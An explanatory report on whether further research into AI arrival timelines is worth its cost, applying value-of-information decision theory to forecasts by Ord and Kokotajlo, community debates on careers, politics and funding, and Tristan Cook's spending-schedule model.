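# The value of further research on AI timelines

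## What does it mean to put a value on a better forecast of when powerful AI arrives?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the world. A complete forecast is a probability distribution that gives the chance of this happening in each year. Governments deciding when to regulate, foundations deciding how fast to spend and students deciding whether to start a doctorate all rely on some view of the date, because a project that takes ten years to produce results is worth much less if AI transforms the world in three. Forecasters have published many such distributions, and their middle estimates can differ by decades.

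More research might improve forecasts of when powerful AI arrives. Whether it is worth the cost depends on what people would do differently if they knew more. Decision theory measures this with the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing.

### Why a timeline is a distribution and not a date

A forecast needs a clear event to predict, and the events in this field are not sharply defined. Forecasters use the terms AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work), human-level AI, superintelligence and transformative AI, and two people who use the same term often mean different things by it. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the problem to hikers climbing into a cloud.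 No single step takes them inside it, yet "inside the cloud" is a useful idea while they plan the route and becomes less useful as they get close. Ord thinks we have already reached the edge of the cloud. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems count as AGI, though Ord sets the bar higher.

His own threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with human ones, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because it matters most for planning. People mostly want their plans to pay off before that point, and plans that pay off later risk serious disruption.

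Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for early arrival, forecasts a different event, the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The distribution that Ord reproduces peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His median, the year with half the probability on either side, is 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own distribution is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Some of the eight years between the medians may therefore reflect the different events being forecast rather than different evidence, since AI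 could match the best experts some time before it doubles the rate of progress.

No single year sums up either distribution. Ord splits Kokotajlo's by American presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would still be wrong nearly two times in three. Someone who hears "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five years, but Kokotajlo puts a 10% chance on the next year and another 10% on dates more than 25 years away. Ord also suspects that some of the public disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Some stress that the world could change within a few years and others that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both statements are true on Ord's own distribution.

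He goes further and argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree and nobody has good grounds for thinking the others see less clearly. That is a good reason for a broad distribution today, but it does not show how much further research could narrow it.

Forecasters also revise their curves. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group where Kokotajlo works, moved its medians for his milestone about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened them slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and clarified that they were forecasting the date if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their forecast therefore leaves out slowdowns that governments might impose, for instance. A foundation that wants the overall chance of early AI has to adjust the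 number using its own estimate of such slowdowns.

These curves draw on a few kinds of research. Some researchers survey people in the field. Grace and colleagues, whose results Ord reproduces for Forethought, asked thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the timelines were about 30% shorter the second time. Others measure trends. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it completes with a given success rate. Modellers use such trends to forecast dates. Panels, forecasting sites and markets collect probabilities from many people and score them once the outcome is known.

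A small model in the August update shows how to turn a trend into a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use it to forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assume that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. The same update derives a doubling time of about 3.5 months from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, which shortens the wait to 15 months and puts the milestone in late 2027. A study that settled the doubling time could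 therefore move this forecast by about half a year, and a value-of-information analysis is a way to estimate how much that change matters.

### The value of information

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out the method for decision-makers who do not know the state of the world but can buy evidence about it before they choose. The problem has four parts: the available acts *a*, the possible states of the world θ, a score *u(a, θ)* for each pairing of an act with a state, and the probability that the decision-maker gives to each state.

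The scores can be in units other than money. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, the director of a clinic must decide whether to adopt a new drug and measures the result in patients cured. The director also measures the loss from further testing in patients cured, so the benefit of better evidence and the loss from getting it are on the same scale. Their method requires a common scale on which each extra unit matters about as much as the last.

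Without evidence, the best the director can do is to pick the act with the highest average score over all the states. Now imagine a clairvoyant who names the true state before the choice. The director would pick the best act for that state, whatever it turned out to be. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the average gain from having the clairvoyant:

EVPI = E[ max over *a* of *u(a, θ)* ] − max over *a* of E[ *u(a, θ)* ]

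Here E is the average over the states, weighted by their probabilities. The decision-maker learns the state before choosing in the left term, but has to choose without knowing it in the right term. EVPI is never negative, and it is the most that any research on the question can be worth, because research can do no better than reveal the answer for certain.

Real studies can be wrong. Write *z* for a study's finding. The decision-maker revises the probabilities in the light of *z* and then picks the act that is best on the revised numbers. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, averages the result over all the findings that the study might produce:

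EVSI = E over *z* of { max over *a* of E[ *u(a, θ)* given *z* ] } − max over *a* of E[ *u(a, θ)* ]

Subtracting a study's cost from the expected value of its information gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain, and the study is worth doing when that gain is above zero. A funder can calculate this before the study begins and use it to decide whether to commission the study.

### Two plans and an uncertain date

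Suppose a foundation wants powerful AI to go well and can afford one of two plans. "Act now" funds work with immediate benefits. "Build first" funds training people and founding institutions, which brings larger benefits later. The foundation thinks there is a 0.3 probability that powerful AI comes early and a 0.7 probability that it comes late. The scores below are invented and use an arbitrary scale.

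| | AI comes early (0.3) | AI comes late (0.7) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Build first | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Best plan, date known | 10 | 9 | 9.3 |

"Act now" has an expected score of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and "build first" has an expected score of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9. Without further evidence, the foundation should build first.

If *p* is the probability of early AI, "act now" scores 4 + 6*p* on average and "build first" scores 9 − 7*p*. The two are equal when 13*p* = 5, so *p* is 5/13, or about 38.5%. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting now is the better plan. It can also be calculated from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. Building first when AI comes early scores 8 points less than acting now, and acting now when AI comes late scores 5 points less than building first, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 8).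 Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend working with these losses because people often find it much easier to judge how much worse one act is than another than to give each an absolute score. A foundation that has no idea what its plans are worth in total may still have a fair idea of which mistake would be worse.

Knowing when AI would arrive, the foundation would act now if it were coming early and build first if it were coming late, for an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3. Its present plan averages 6.9, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 9.3 − 6.9 = 2.4. This equals 0.3 × 8, because the present plan is a mistake in 30% of cases and loses 8 points each time.

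We can replace the clairvoyant with a study that is right 80% of the time, whether or not AI arrives early. The study correctly finds "early" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and wrongly finds it with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the total probability of an "early" finding is 0.38. Given that finding, the probability of early AI is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

| Finding | Chance of the finding | Chance of early AI, given the finding | Best plan | Expected score |
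|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.38 | 63% | Act now | 7.79 |
| Late | 0.62 | 10% | Build first | 8.32 |

Weighting the two findings by their probabilities, the foundation expects 0.38 × 7.79 + 0.62 × 8.32 = 8.12. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is 8.12 − 6.9 = 1.22, about half the value of certainty. A more accurate study would come closer to that value.

The foundation should therefore pay for the study if it costs less than the equivalent of 1.22 points, and it should refuse any research on the date, however good, that costs more than 2.4. Raiffa and Schlaifer's bound also applies to research beyond the study. Once the foundation has budgeted for the 80% study, it still loses an average of 2.4 − 1.22 = 1.18 points to the remaining uncertainty, so it can rule out any larger programme that would add more than the equivalent of 1.18 points to the cost.

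### When a finding is worth nothing

A finding has value only if it can change the choice. In the example, a "late" finding makes the foundation more confident but has no value for its decision, since it was going to build first anyway. The whole 1.22 comes from the 38% of cases in which the study finds "early" and the foundation switches.

A study that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of early AI by four if it finds "early" and divides them by four if it finds "late". An "early" finding would still leave a foundation that starts below about 13.5% under the threshold, and a "late" finding would still leave one that starts above about 71% over it. In both cases, neither finding would change the foundation's decision, so EVSI is exactly zero, even though the foundation would learn a good deal from the study. Perfect information is worth most to a foundation that starts at the threshold,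 where it would add 3.1 points, and is worth less the further the foundation starts from the threshold in either direction.

The value of a study depends on the reader's current forecast, as the two real forecasts show. If "early" means within five years, Ord puts the chance at about 1 in 5 for his event, which is below the threshold, so on the example's scores he should build first. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies a chance of at least one half for his event, so he should act now. The 80% study is worth 0.48 points to someone at 20% and 1.2 points to someone at 50%. Because the two events differ, this doesn't show which of them should want more research, but it does show that a study can be worth more than twice as much to one reader as to another with the same plans and scores.

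The finding must also arrive in time. The formula for EVSI assumes that the evidence comes before the choice and that the options are as good after the wait as before it. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI timelines. In his essay for Forethought, Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear until the events arrive, when only hurried responses will be left. The value of research therefore depends on its lead time, meaning how much earlier it delivers an answer than events would have. Waiting can also make the options worse. Suppose that waiting for the study cuts the score of "act now" in the early case from 10 to 8, because the foundation starts late. The expected score with the study then drops from 8.12 to 7.64, and the study's value from 1.22 to 0.74.

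The choice must also matter. If every score in the example were divided by ten, the threshold would stay at 38.5% and the same findings would prompt the same switches, but the study would be worth only 0.12. A third plan that did tolerably well in either case would also lower the value of knowing the date, because mistakes would do less harm. The calculation does not depend on how interesting the subject is or how much people argue about it publicly.

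The formulas use the decision-maker's own probabilities, so a foundation that is overconfident about AI timelines will calculate a low value for research it badly needs. A foundation that gives early AI a 5% probability will calculate that the 80% study is worthless. But if the evidence supported 30%, it would unknowingly give up 1.22 points by skipping the study.

The other assumption is that doing the research leaves the world as it was. The statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers a decision-maker's expected score depends on this assumption. *The Value of Knowledge*, a philosophical study of the theorem, states the condition explicitly: the experiment must not relevantly affect the state, and the acts available afterwards must be equivalent to those available before. A study that a foundation reads in private nearly meets this condition, but a published forecast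 may not. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without incident, many people who heard of *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, rather than the illustrative scenario its writers intended, will dismiss the writers or their wider community. They would then have less influence over policy than before publication, and some of the plans the forecast was supposed to inform would be harder to carry out. Funders of public forecasts should count that possible loss against the forecasts' value.

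## Which decisions would change if the date were better known?

A better forecast can only pay for itself through the decisions it changes. Some campaigners doubt that it would change many. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced models. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, wrote that people worried about AI already know enough to act and should choose plans that don't depend on the forecast. Two days later a commenter with the username tlevin disagreed and listed five questions that a narrower forecast would help to answer:

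- Will the present US administration make the most important choices about AI?
- Will the people who make those choices remember what anyone said in 2025?
- Can newcomers afford to spend years training?
- When should philanthropists spend their money?
- Will the most transformative models resemble today's?

tlevin used "timeline" to mean the distribution of dates on which people will make the most important decisions about building transformative AI. Those dates can differ from the date the technology arrives.

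The date at which the best choice changes varies from decision to decision. Research that settled whether powerful AI will come before 2029 would change several decisions, while research that moved a forecast from 2060 to 2080 would change almost none.

### Training or starting work

People who train first give up work now to do better work later, and they lose out if the important years pass while they are still studying. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), compared a brilliant young recruit who needs three to five years of study with an experienced researcher who can contribute at once but probably has little room to improve. If AGI is more than about five years away, he thinks the field should mostly invest in recruits like the first.

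The right cut-off also depends on how much the training helps. If a trainee does nothing useful during the course and afterwards does *k* times as much good per year as an untrained worker, training is the better choice when more than 1/*k* of what matters happens after the course ends. Benjamin Todd, who was preparing an AI career guide for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, replied to Elmore that people can get about ten times more leverage by building up their skills, organisations or movements. With a tenfold gain, training is the better choice unless more than 90% of what matters happens before the course ends. Neither Kokotajlo's forecast nor Ord's comes close to that figure for a course of two or three years, so a better forecast would be of little use to a person who can expect such a gain.

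The date matters more when the gain is small. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, June 2026), published in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, Multiplier, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their CV would count for more and the advantage would disappear. If they treat a median forecast of the end of 2033 as a deadline, the two options tie, because seven years of work at the ordinary rate equals five years at 1.4 times that rate.

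When a distribution of arrival dates replaces the deadline, the degree comes out narrowly ahead. tlevin then makes two further changes. The first is to weight each period by the importance of the decisions people will make in it, because important decisions will continue after AI passes any particular milestone. The weights come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% for 2029–32, 20% for 2033–36 and 40% for everything later. They give more weight to later years than his forecast of capabilities does, which tlevin summarises as a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

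The second change adjusts for leverage, meaning how much difference a given amount of work makes in each case. tlevin argues that work makes more difference if AI comes soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem and they can target companies, techniques and political leaders they already know. The example therefore triples the weight before 2029 and cuts the weight after 2036 to a third. Greenblatt's weights become 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44, 24, 19 and 13 after rescaling to total 100. tlevin calls the result the DIAL distribution, short for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

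The last two columns of this table are calculated from the post's figures and leave out the period after 2036, which is worth the same with or without the degree.

| Weights | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of decisions | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 63 |
| Adjusted for leverage | 44 | 24 | 19 | 87 | 60.2 |

Starting work scores the full weight of all three periods. Taking the degree scores nothing before 2029 and 1.4 times the weight of the other two periods. That gives 1.4 × 45 = 63 on the first row. On the second row it gives 1.4 × 43 = 60.2, well behind starting work.

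The choice switches once more than 28.6% (0.4/1.4) of the weight up to 2036 falls before 2029. Greenblatt's unadjusted weights put 15 of 60 there, or 25%. If the weight on the first period rose from 15 to 18 and the other two stayed the same, both options would score 63. A leverage multiplier of 1.2 on the years before 2029 would produce this tie, and tlevin uses 3.

When the two options score nearly the same, a small change in the forecast can change which is better, but the wrong choice loses little. With the unadjusted weights, a student who wrongly starts work scores 60 instead of 63, a loss of about 5%. If a study raised the share before 2029 from 25% to 30%, the degree would score 58.8, so the student would switch to starting work and gain 1.2 points. With the leverage-adjusted weights, the wrong choice loses 26.8 points out of 87, or 31%. But those weights put about 51% before 2029,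 so the forecast would have to change a lot to change the answer.

Near the threshold, research is worth a lot if it clearly shows which side of 2029 a decisive choice about AI will fall on, and very little if it moves the odds by a few points. Suppose there is a single such choice, and it will fall in one of the three periods with probabilities proportional to the unadjusted weights. A student who knew the period would start work if it was the first and take the degree otherwise, scoring 15 + 63 = 78 on average, compared with 63 without that knowledge. If the important decisions are spread over several periods, even perfect knowledge of their dates is worth less, because the student has to pick one path for all of them.

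This student's choice depends more on the leverage multiplier than on the forecast, and there is little evidence for the multiplier. tlevin says the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong" and came from crudely reusing the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its introduction calls a rough research note, also disputes the direction of the adjustment. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives reasons why work might count for more if AI comes later. If AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world gains 8 to 18 more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions, and governments have time to use AI tools to make better decisions. Without a multiplier, the degree comes out ahead on Greenblatt's weights, and a multiplier that favoured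 later dates would widen its lead. Research on leverage could therefore be more useful to the student than research on dates.

The example also assumes that students do no good while studying. Elmore told Todd that people who come to PauseAI for career advice often make this mistake and rule out a PhD as if they could do nothing useful before finishing it. She organised students while at Harvard and thinks a doctorate can bring authority and flexible hours. With the leverage-adjusted weights, the two options would be equal again if a master's student did about 61% as much good while studying as they would have done in a job. A student who expects to be active on campus therefore has less reason to worry about the date.

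The same reasoning applies to career choice. A commenter on *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Miles Brundage, 2022) noted that early dates favour technical research over policy careers, because the benefits of technical research come sooner. The commenter also thought people who recruit for the field should look for promising technical researchers if AI is coming soon and build up the policy field if it's coming somewhat later. The essay had argued that most sensible actions are the same on most timelines. The commenter answered that the broad goals may be the same but many specific actions aren't.

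### The present US administration

Political strategy has an unusually sharp cut-off in January 2029, when the next president takes office. OscarD, another commenter on Elmore's post, used that date to consider which party a specialist in partisan influence should get to know. The more likely transformative AI is to arrive before then, the more sense it makes to specialise in Republicans. If it comes later, OscarD gives the Democrats about a 50% chance of holding the presidency.

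Let *q* be the probability that the key decisions come in the present term. Under those assumptions, the chance that a Republican is president when they come is 0.5 + 0.5*q*, which is at least one half. Someone equally good at working with either party should therefore choose Republicans whatever the date, and a better forecast would only tell them how strongly to specialise. Suppose instead that they are 1.5 times as effective with Democrats because of their contacts or sympathies. They should then choose Democrats if *q* is below 20%. They would choose Republicans under Kokotajlo's 28% for the current term, but Democrats under Greenblatt's 15% weight on decisions before 2029. The 1.5 is invented, but plenty of people are better placed with one party than the other, and their choice could depend on which estimate is right.

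Policy design depends less on the date than partisan strategy does. David Manheim, also replying to Elmore, argued that if the world faces 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival, it needs the same policies whether that happens in five years or seven. He acknowledged important political differences, but even these are small in his example, because five and seven years from April 2025, when he wrote, both fall within the presidential term that begins in 2029. Moving the date from early 2030 to early 2028, also a two-year shift, would change who is president but not which policies are needed.

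tlevin also thinks the date matters politically because public communication gains value, relative to research and building organisations, if the key decision-makers will still remember what people said in 2025. This advantage shrinks gradually as memories fade and officials leave. A campaigner would need to know roughly how many years away the decisions are, and a difference of a few years would change how much to spend on publicity but probably not whether to publish at all.

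Campaigners for a pause in AI development also have to decide when to press hardest. David Kristoffersson raised with Elmore the researcher Carl Shulman's view that pushing too early might spoil the chance of an agreement when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. If campaigning uses up political support, campaigners need a good forecast of that moment. Elmore thinks PauseAI will gain support with time and conversation, and she wants people to hear the idea before any accident that would make them want a pause. Will Aldred supported her with a passage by Evan Hubinger on how American presidents tend to gain influence when they get laws through Congress. If influence grows with use, campaigners should push now, and a better forecast wouldn't change that.

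Knowing the date better could change how groups seeking an AI pause campaign. A commenter called calebp said that anyone working on a pause should want to know how soon warning shots will come and whether they will come before people lose control. Timing also affects how fast such a group should use its limited staff and money. A group that expects a decisive year soon might spend everything on it, while one that expects a long campaign has to keep enough money to pay its staff.

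### Research tied to today's models

Wentworth argued that alignment researchers can mostly ignore timelines when deciding what to work on. He estimated that at any time it would take about 18 months to implement the best current idea for aligning AI, run basic tests and deploy it. He thought six months was closer to the truth but gave 18 to allow for overoptimistic planning. If AGI is further off than that, he argued, researchers should be improving their understanding and looking for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100.

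Wentworth bases the 18 months on a rule of thumb about software projects. A competent team that takes longer has usually run into an unsolved research problem, he said, and more engineering time will not solve it. A commenter called sudo asked what would follow if deployment took five years. Wentworth replied that he would then care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. His conclusion therefore depends on how long it takes to put an alignment idea into practice.

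Wentworth's rule also gives a different answer now. In 2022, as he noted, most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months, so researchers could easily treat the question as settled. Kokotajlo has since put a 10% chance on his milestone arriving within a year. A researcher who shares his forecast should want to know whether the figure for the next 18 months is 5% or 30%, because that affects whether to start deploying the best available method. Ord puts only a 10% chance on his event arriving within three years, so Wentworth's advice changes less for someone who shares Ord's forecast.

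Critics in the same thread thought differences between longer timelines mattered too. Daniel Paleka argued that whether AGI comes within 10 years or in 10 to 30 is closely related to whether the first dangerous models will resemble today's. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, mostly focus on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Paleka thought much of this work might fail completely on another architecture. Someone choosing between work on transformers and more general theory would therefore switch to theory once their expected timeline reached some point between 10 and 30 years.

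Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters a great deal but thought people should investigate it directly, because the type of system that takes off first determines the date, not the other way around. Adam Jermyn disagreed in part. He said that if the world lost the ability to make chips, his timeline would get longer for a reason unrelated to architecture, and the extra time would let researchers find more efficient designs. So evidence about the date can be evidence about the architecture. But for researchers deciding whether to study transformers, the date is only a proxy, and they would usually learn more from a study of how far current methods can go than from one that narrowed the date by five years.

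An AI safety researcher commenting on Brundage's essay said their choice of work would depend more on the date. With five years left, they would scale up the most promising present methods, despite their flaws. With 10 years, they would try to make conceptual progress that others could scale up later. With 20, they would spend more time building the field, such as by clarifying the problems and mentoring people. They suggested that the logarithm of the deadline matters more than the deadline itself, so the difference between 5 and 10 years is very important, while the difference between 20 and 25 is much less so. They guessed that 25–50% of AI safety researchers would also find better timelines quite useful for choosing technical problems.

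That guess and Wentworth's claim can't both be right about the same researchers, and the disagreement is partly about how research works. Wentworth expects the progress that matters to come from solving problems that hold up many approaches at once, so that work on deep questions also yields tools for the near term. His example is his own work on abstraction, which began with theoretical questions about agents and may also help interpretability. If he's right, researchers lose little by choosing long-term work. But sudo argued that some research, such as attempts to define agency, becomes useful only after many years. If so, researchers who misjudge the date could spend a decade on work that arrives too late.

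Zach Stein-Perlman added that policy people find timelines quite relevant to their decisions. He worried that readers would take Wentworth's claim about alignment research to mean that timelines don't matter for strategy in general. When Wentworth asked which policy decisions Stein-Perlman meant, Steven Byrnes pointed him to Shulman's comments on Brundage's essay, which concern large sums of money.

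### Spending and very large purchases

Philanthropists can invest their money and spend it later, when they know more and have better projects to fund. tlevin thinks the arguments for waiting become much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away. Tristan Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* models how much a funder gains by basing its spending schedule on accurate timelines.

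Shulman argued that timelines affect how much to spend on individual interventions. Some could use up nearly all the money available to effective altruism, the movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good with what they have. Their benefits depend on powerful AI arriving before the effect wears off. He said that doubling the probability of AGI in the next 10 years doubles the chance that such an intervention will matter, and so justifies spending twice as much on it. That could decide whether a funder supports it.

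Brundage asked for examples because he could think of few. Shulman replied that AI companies, chip production and US political spending could absorb billions of dollars a year, and the first two tens of billions or more. Funding one preferred company at the cutting edge could use the movement's entire budget. He added that funders compare expensive pandemic work, such as protective equipment and better detection of new diseases, with what the same money could achieve on AI.

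The exchange made Brundage soften his position. He conceded that decisions to fund a preferred company or buy computing power could depend more on timelines than the policy work he had in mind, and said that if he rewrote his essay he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample that justified some further research. He still thought these decisions depended on timelines less than it first appears. A stake in a leading company could be valuable on long timelines too, because it gives the funder influence over norms and policy, and profits from weaker AI could replenish the funder's money in the meantime. If buying a stake were a mistake, he expected the reason to be something other than timelines, such as the risk of speeding up a race.

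Wentworth guessed that if someone bought up all the chips, manufacturers would raise prices within months and expand production within about two years. If the buyer bought the manufacturers instead, he guessed that new companies would enter the market in roughly five years. Either purchase would therefore provide a delay or an advantage for only a few years, and he thought no one would seriously consider it unless AGI were about five years away or less.

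Suppose a purchase costs 2 units and does 10 units of good if powerful AI arrives within five years, and none otherwise. It is worth making if the probability of arrival within that time is above 20%. Ord's forecast of about 1 in 5 for his event is at that threshold, and Kokotajlo's implied probability of at least one half is well above it. A funder should pay at most 2 units if the probability is 20%, and at most 3 if it is 30%. If each unit stood for a billion dollars, a study that moved the estimate from 20% to 30% would raise the most a funder should pay by a billion dollars. The units are invented, but so much money is at stake that even a small percentage error in the amount would cost more than most research projects.

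The value of large, long-term projects outside AI also depends on the date, and over a much wider range. A commenter in the thread on Brundage's essay pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years, since AGI will more likely than not arrive first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI is the same in every year that it has not yet arrived. The chance that the technology takes effect first is then 35% with a median of 20 years and 59% with a median of 40 years. The value of the project rises by more than two-thirds between medians that Wentworth would treat as the same. A funder that supports both AI work and slow projects in other fields therefore has reason to care about medians decades away. Ozzie Gooen, replying to Elmore, suggested for that reason that Open Philanthropy, a large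 funder with heavy spending outside AI, should spend more on investigating these questions.

### The median and the next three years

Greenblatt doubts that precise timelines matter much. In September 2025 he wrote that a median timeline of 15 years rather than 6 makes no great difference to what people should do. He thought moderate differences in the chance of very short timelines matter more. He said strategy should potentially change substantially if the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years went from 20% to 50%. He also thought the chance of very powerful AI under the present US administration was relevant to policy, and that somewhat precise forecasts help some people already working on safety set priorities.

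His two comparisons overlap more than they seem to. If the yearly chance is again constant, a 15-year median implies a 13% chance within three years, and a 6-year median implies 29%. Moving from one median to the other would change a decision that switches at a 20% chance within three years, but not one that switches at 35%. On the same assumption, raising the three-year chance from 20% to 50% means shortening the median from about 9 years to 3.

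Real forecasts don't have a constant yearly chance, so Greenblatt could be right. Two people could both give a 20% chance to the next three years and disagree only about later years. One might put most of the remaining probability on years four to eight and the other on years ten to thirty. Their medians would be far apart, but they would agree on any purchase or political plan that depends only on the next three years. Research that reconciled their medians wouldn't help with those decisions, though it could help the funder with the 30-year project.

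People also disagree about how harmful each mistake is. One commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over fairly well if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines carries over less well if AI comes early. If so, acting early is the less harmful mistake. In the two-plan example, reducing the loss from that mistake from 5 points to 2 would lower the threshold for acting now from 38.5% to 20%. The foundation's 30% estimate would then be above the threshold, so it would switch to acting now without any new evidence about the date.

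Greenblatt advises people to argue hard about timelines only when there seems to be a large chance that AI is very close, such as more than 25% within two years. He acknowledges that some people's estimates won't get that high until it is too late, because they expect a single large advance to produce very fast progress. He thinks they should make the case for the risk without relying on dates, perhaps by arguing that AI could arrive quickly and unexpectedly and that people should act now.

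## How much would better timelines improve spending on AI risk?

Only one published model seems to quantify how much a better forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would improve a decision. Tristan Cook, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI and large-scale suffering, posted it in December 2022 as *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. In the model, a funder with a few billion dollars wants AGI to go well and must decide how much to spend each year and how much to save. Saving for too long leaves money unspent when AGI arrives, while spending too early gives up years of investment growth. Each extra dollar spent in a year also buys less than the one before.

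### From a forecast to a spending schedule

Cook extended a model that he and Corlouer had published two months earlier in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). The model has a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have for AI risk. The funder buys research, meaning technical knowledge about making AI safe and the people who have it, and influence, meaning control over how AI gets built, for example through personal contacts or new laws. Unspent money earns a return that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.

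Doubling a year's research budget makes research grow only 23% faster, and doubling the influence budget makes influence grow 15% faster. Influence also has a half-life of about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. If a funder bought influence in 2023 and never added to it, only about 2% would be left by 2039.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The probability that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. In the "medium difficulty" version, AGI arriving immediately would have a 10% chance of going well. If *f(t)* is the forecast probability of AGI at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the chance that it goes well given the preparedness built up by then, the funder's utility is

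U = ∫ *Q(t)* · *f(t)* · e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

The last factor is a discount of about 2% a year for the chance that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless. Utility is therefore the discounted probability that AGI goes well, so it can't exceed 1. A program searches for the spending schedule with the highest utility.

The best spending schedule depends heavily on the forecast. At medium difficulty, the best schedule is to spend an average of about 30% of the fund each year from 2022 to 2030 if the median date is 2030, compared with about 12% if the median is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050.

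In the follow-up post, Cook's funder is unsure which of two forecasts to believe. Model A is short, with a median of 2027 and half its probability between 2025 and 2030. Model B is the community forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with a median of 2039 and half its probability between 2030 and 2060. The funder assigns probability *p* to A being the right model and the rest to B. When *p* is 50%, the combined forecast has a median of 2030. Each value of *p* has its own best schedule. Cook calculates the value of a change in *p* by comparing the old schedule with the new one, scoring both using the new *p*.

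### What the wrong schedule costs

Cook reports results at medium difficulty for the spending model and for an alternate model based on capacity, which includes skills, people and trust as well as money. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first. Instead of setting a budget, the user of this model chooses when to "crunch", using up capacity on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date.

| Model | Schedule | Utility if A is true | Utility if B is true |
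|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Best for A | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Spending | Best for B | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Capacity | Best for A | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Capacity | Best for B | 0.113 | 0.217 |

In the spending model, a funder who is certain of B when A is true would gain 20% by switching schedules, and one who is certain of A when B is true would gain 35%. The post's summary reverses these gains, giving 40% for moving from B to A and 20% for moving from A to B. This report instead uses the figures in the body, because they follow from the four utilities and fit the rest of Cook's discussion.

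In the capacity model, the corresponding gains are 18% and 45%. Cook thinks accurate timelines matter more here partly because saved capacity grows faster than saved money, so crunching early gives up more. Oddly, the best plan in this model is to crunch hardest after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. Cook and Corlouer explain that this is because capacity is then growing faster than the probability of AGI is falling, but a commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found the result so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was a reason to reject the model.

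Cook also varied the difficulty of making AGI safe. Funders gain most from better timelines when they are mistakenly confident in short timelines and the problem is hard. They gain least when the problem is easy, probably because they do well on any spending schedule.

Changing the credence by less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing, and Cook says even a move from 40% to 60% makes very little difference. The best spending schedule for a 50% credence is close to the best one for 55%, and small departures from the best schedule lose little value.

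### Learning which forecast is right

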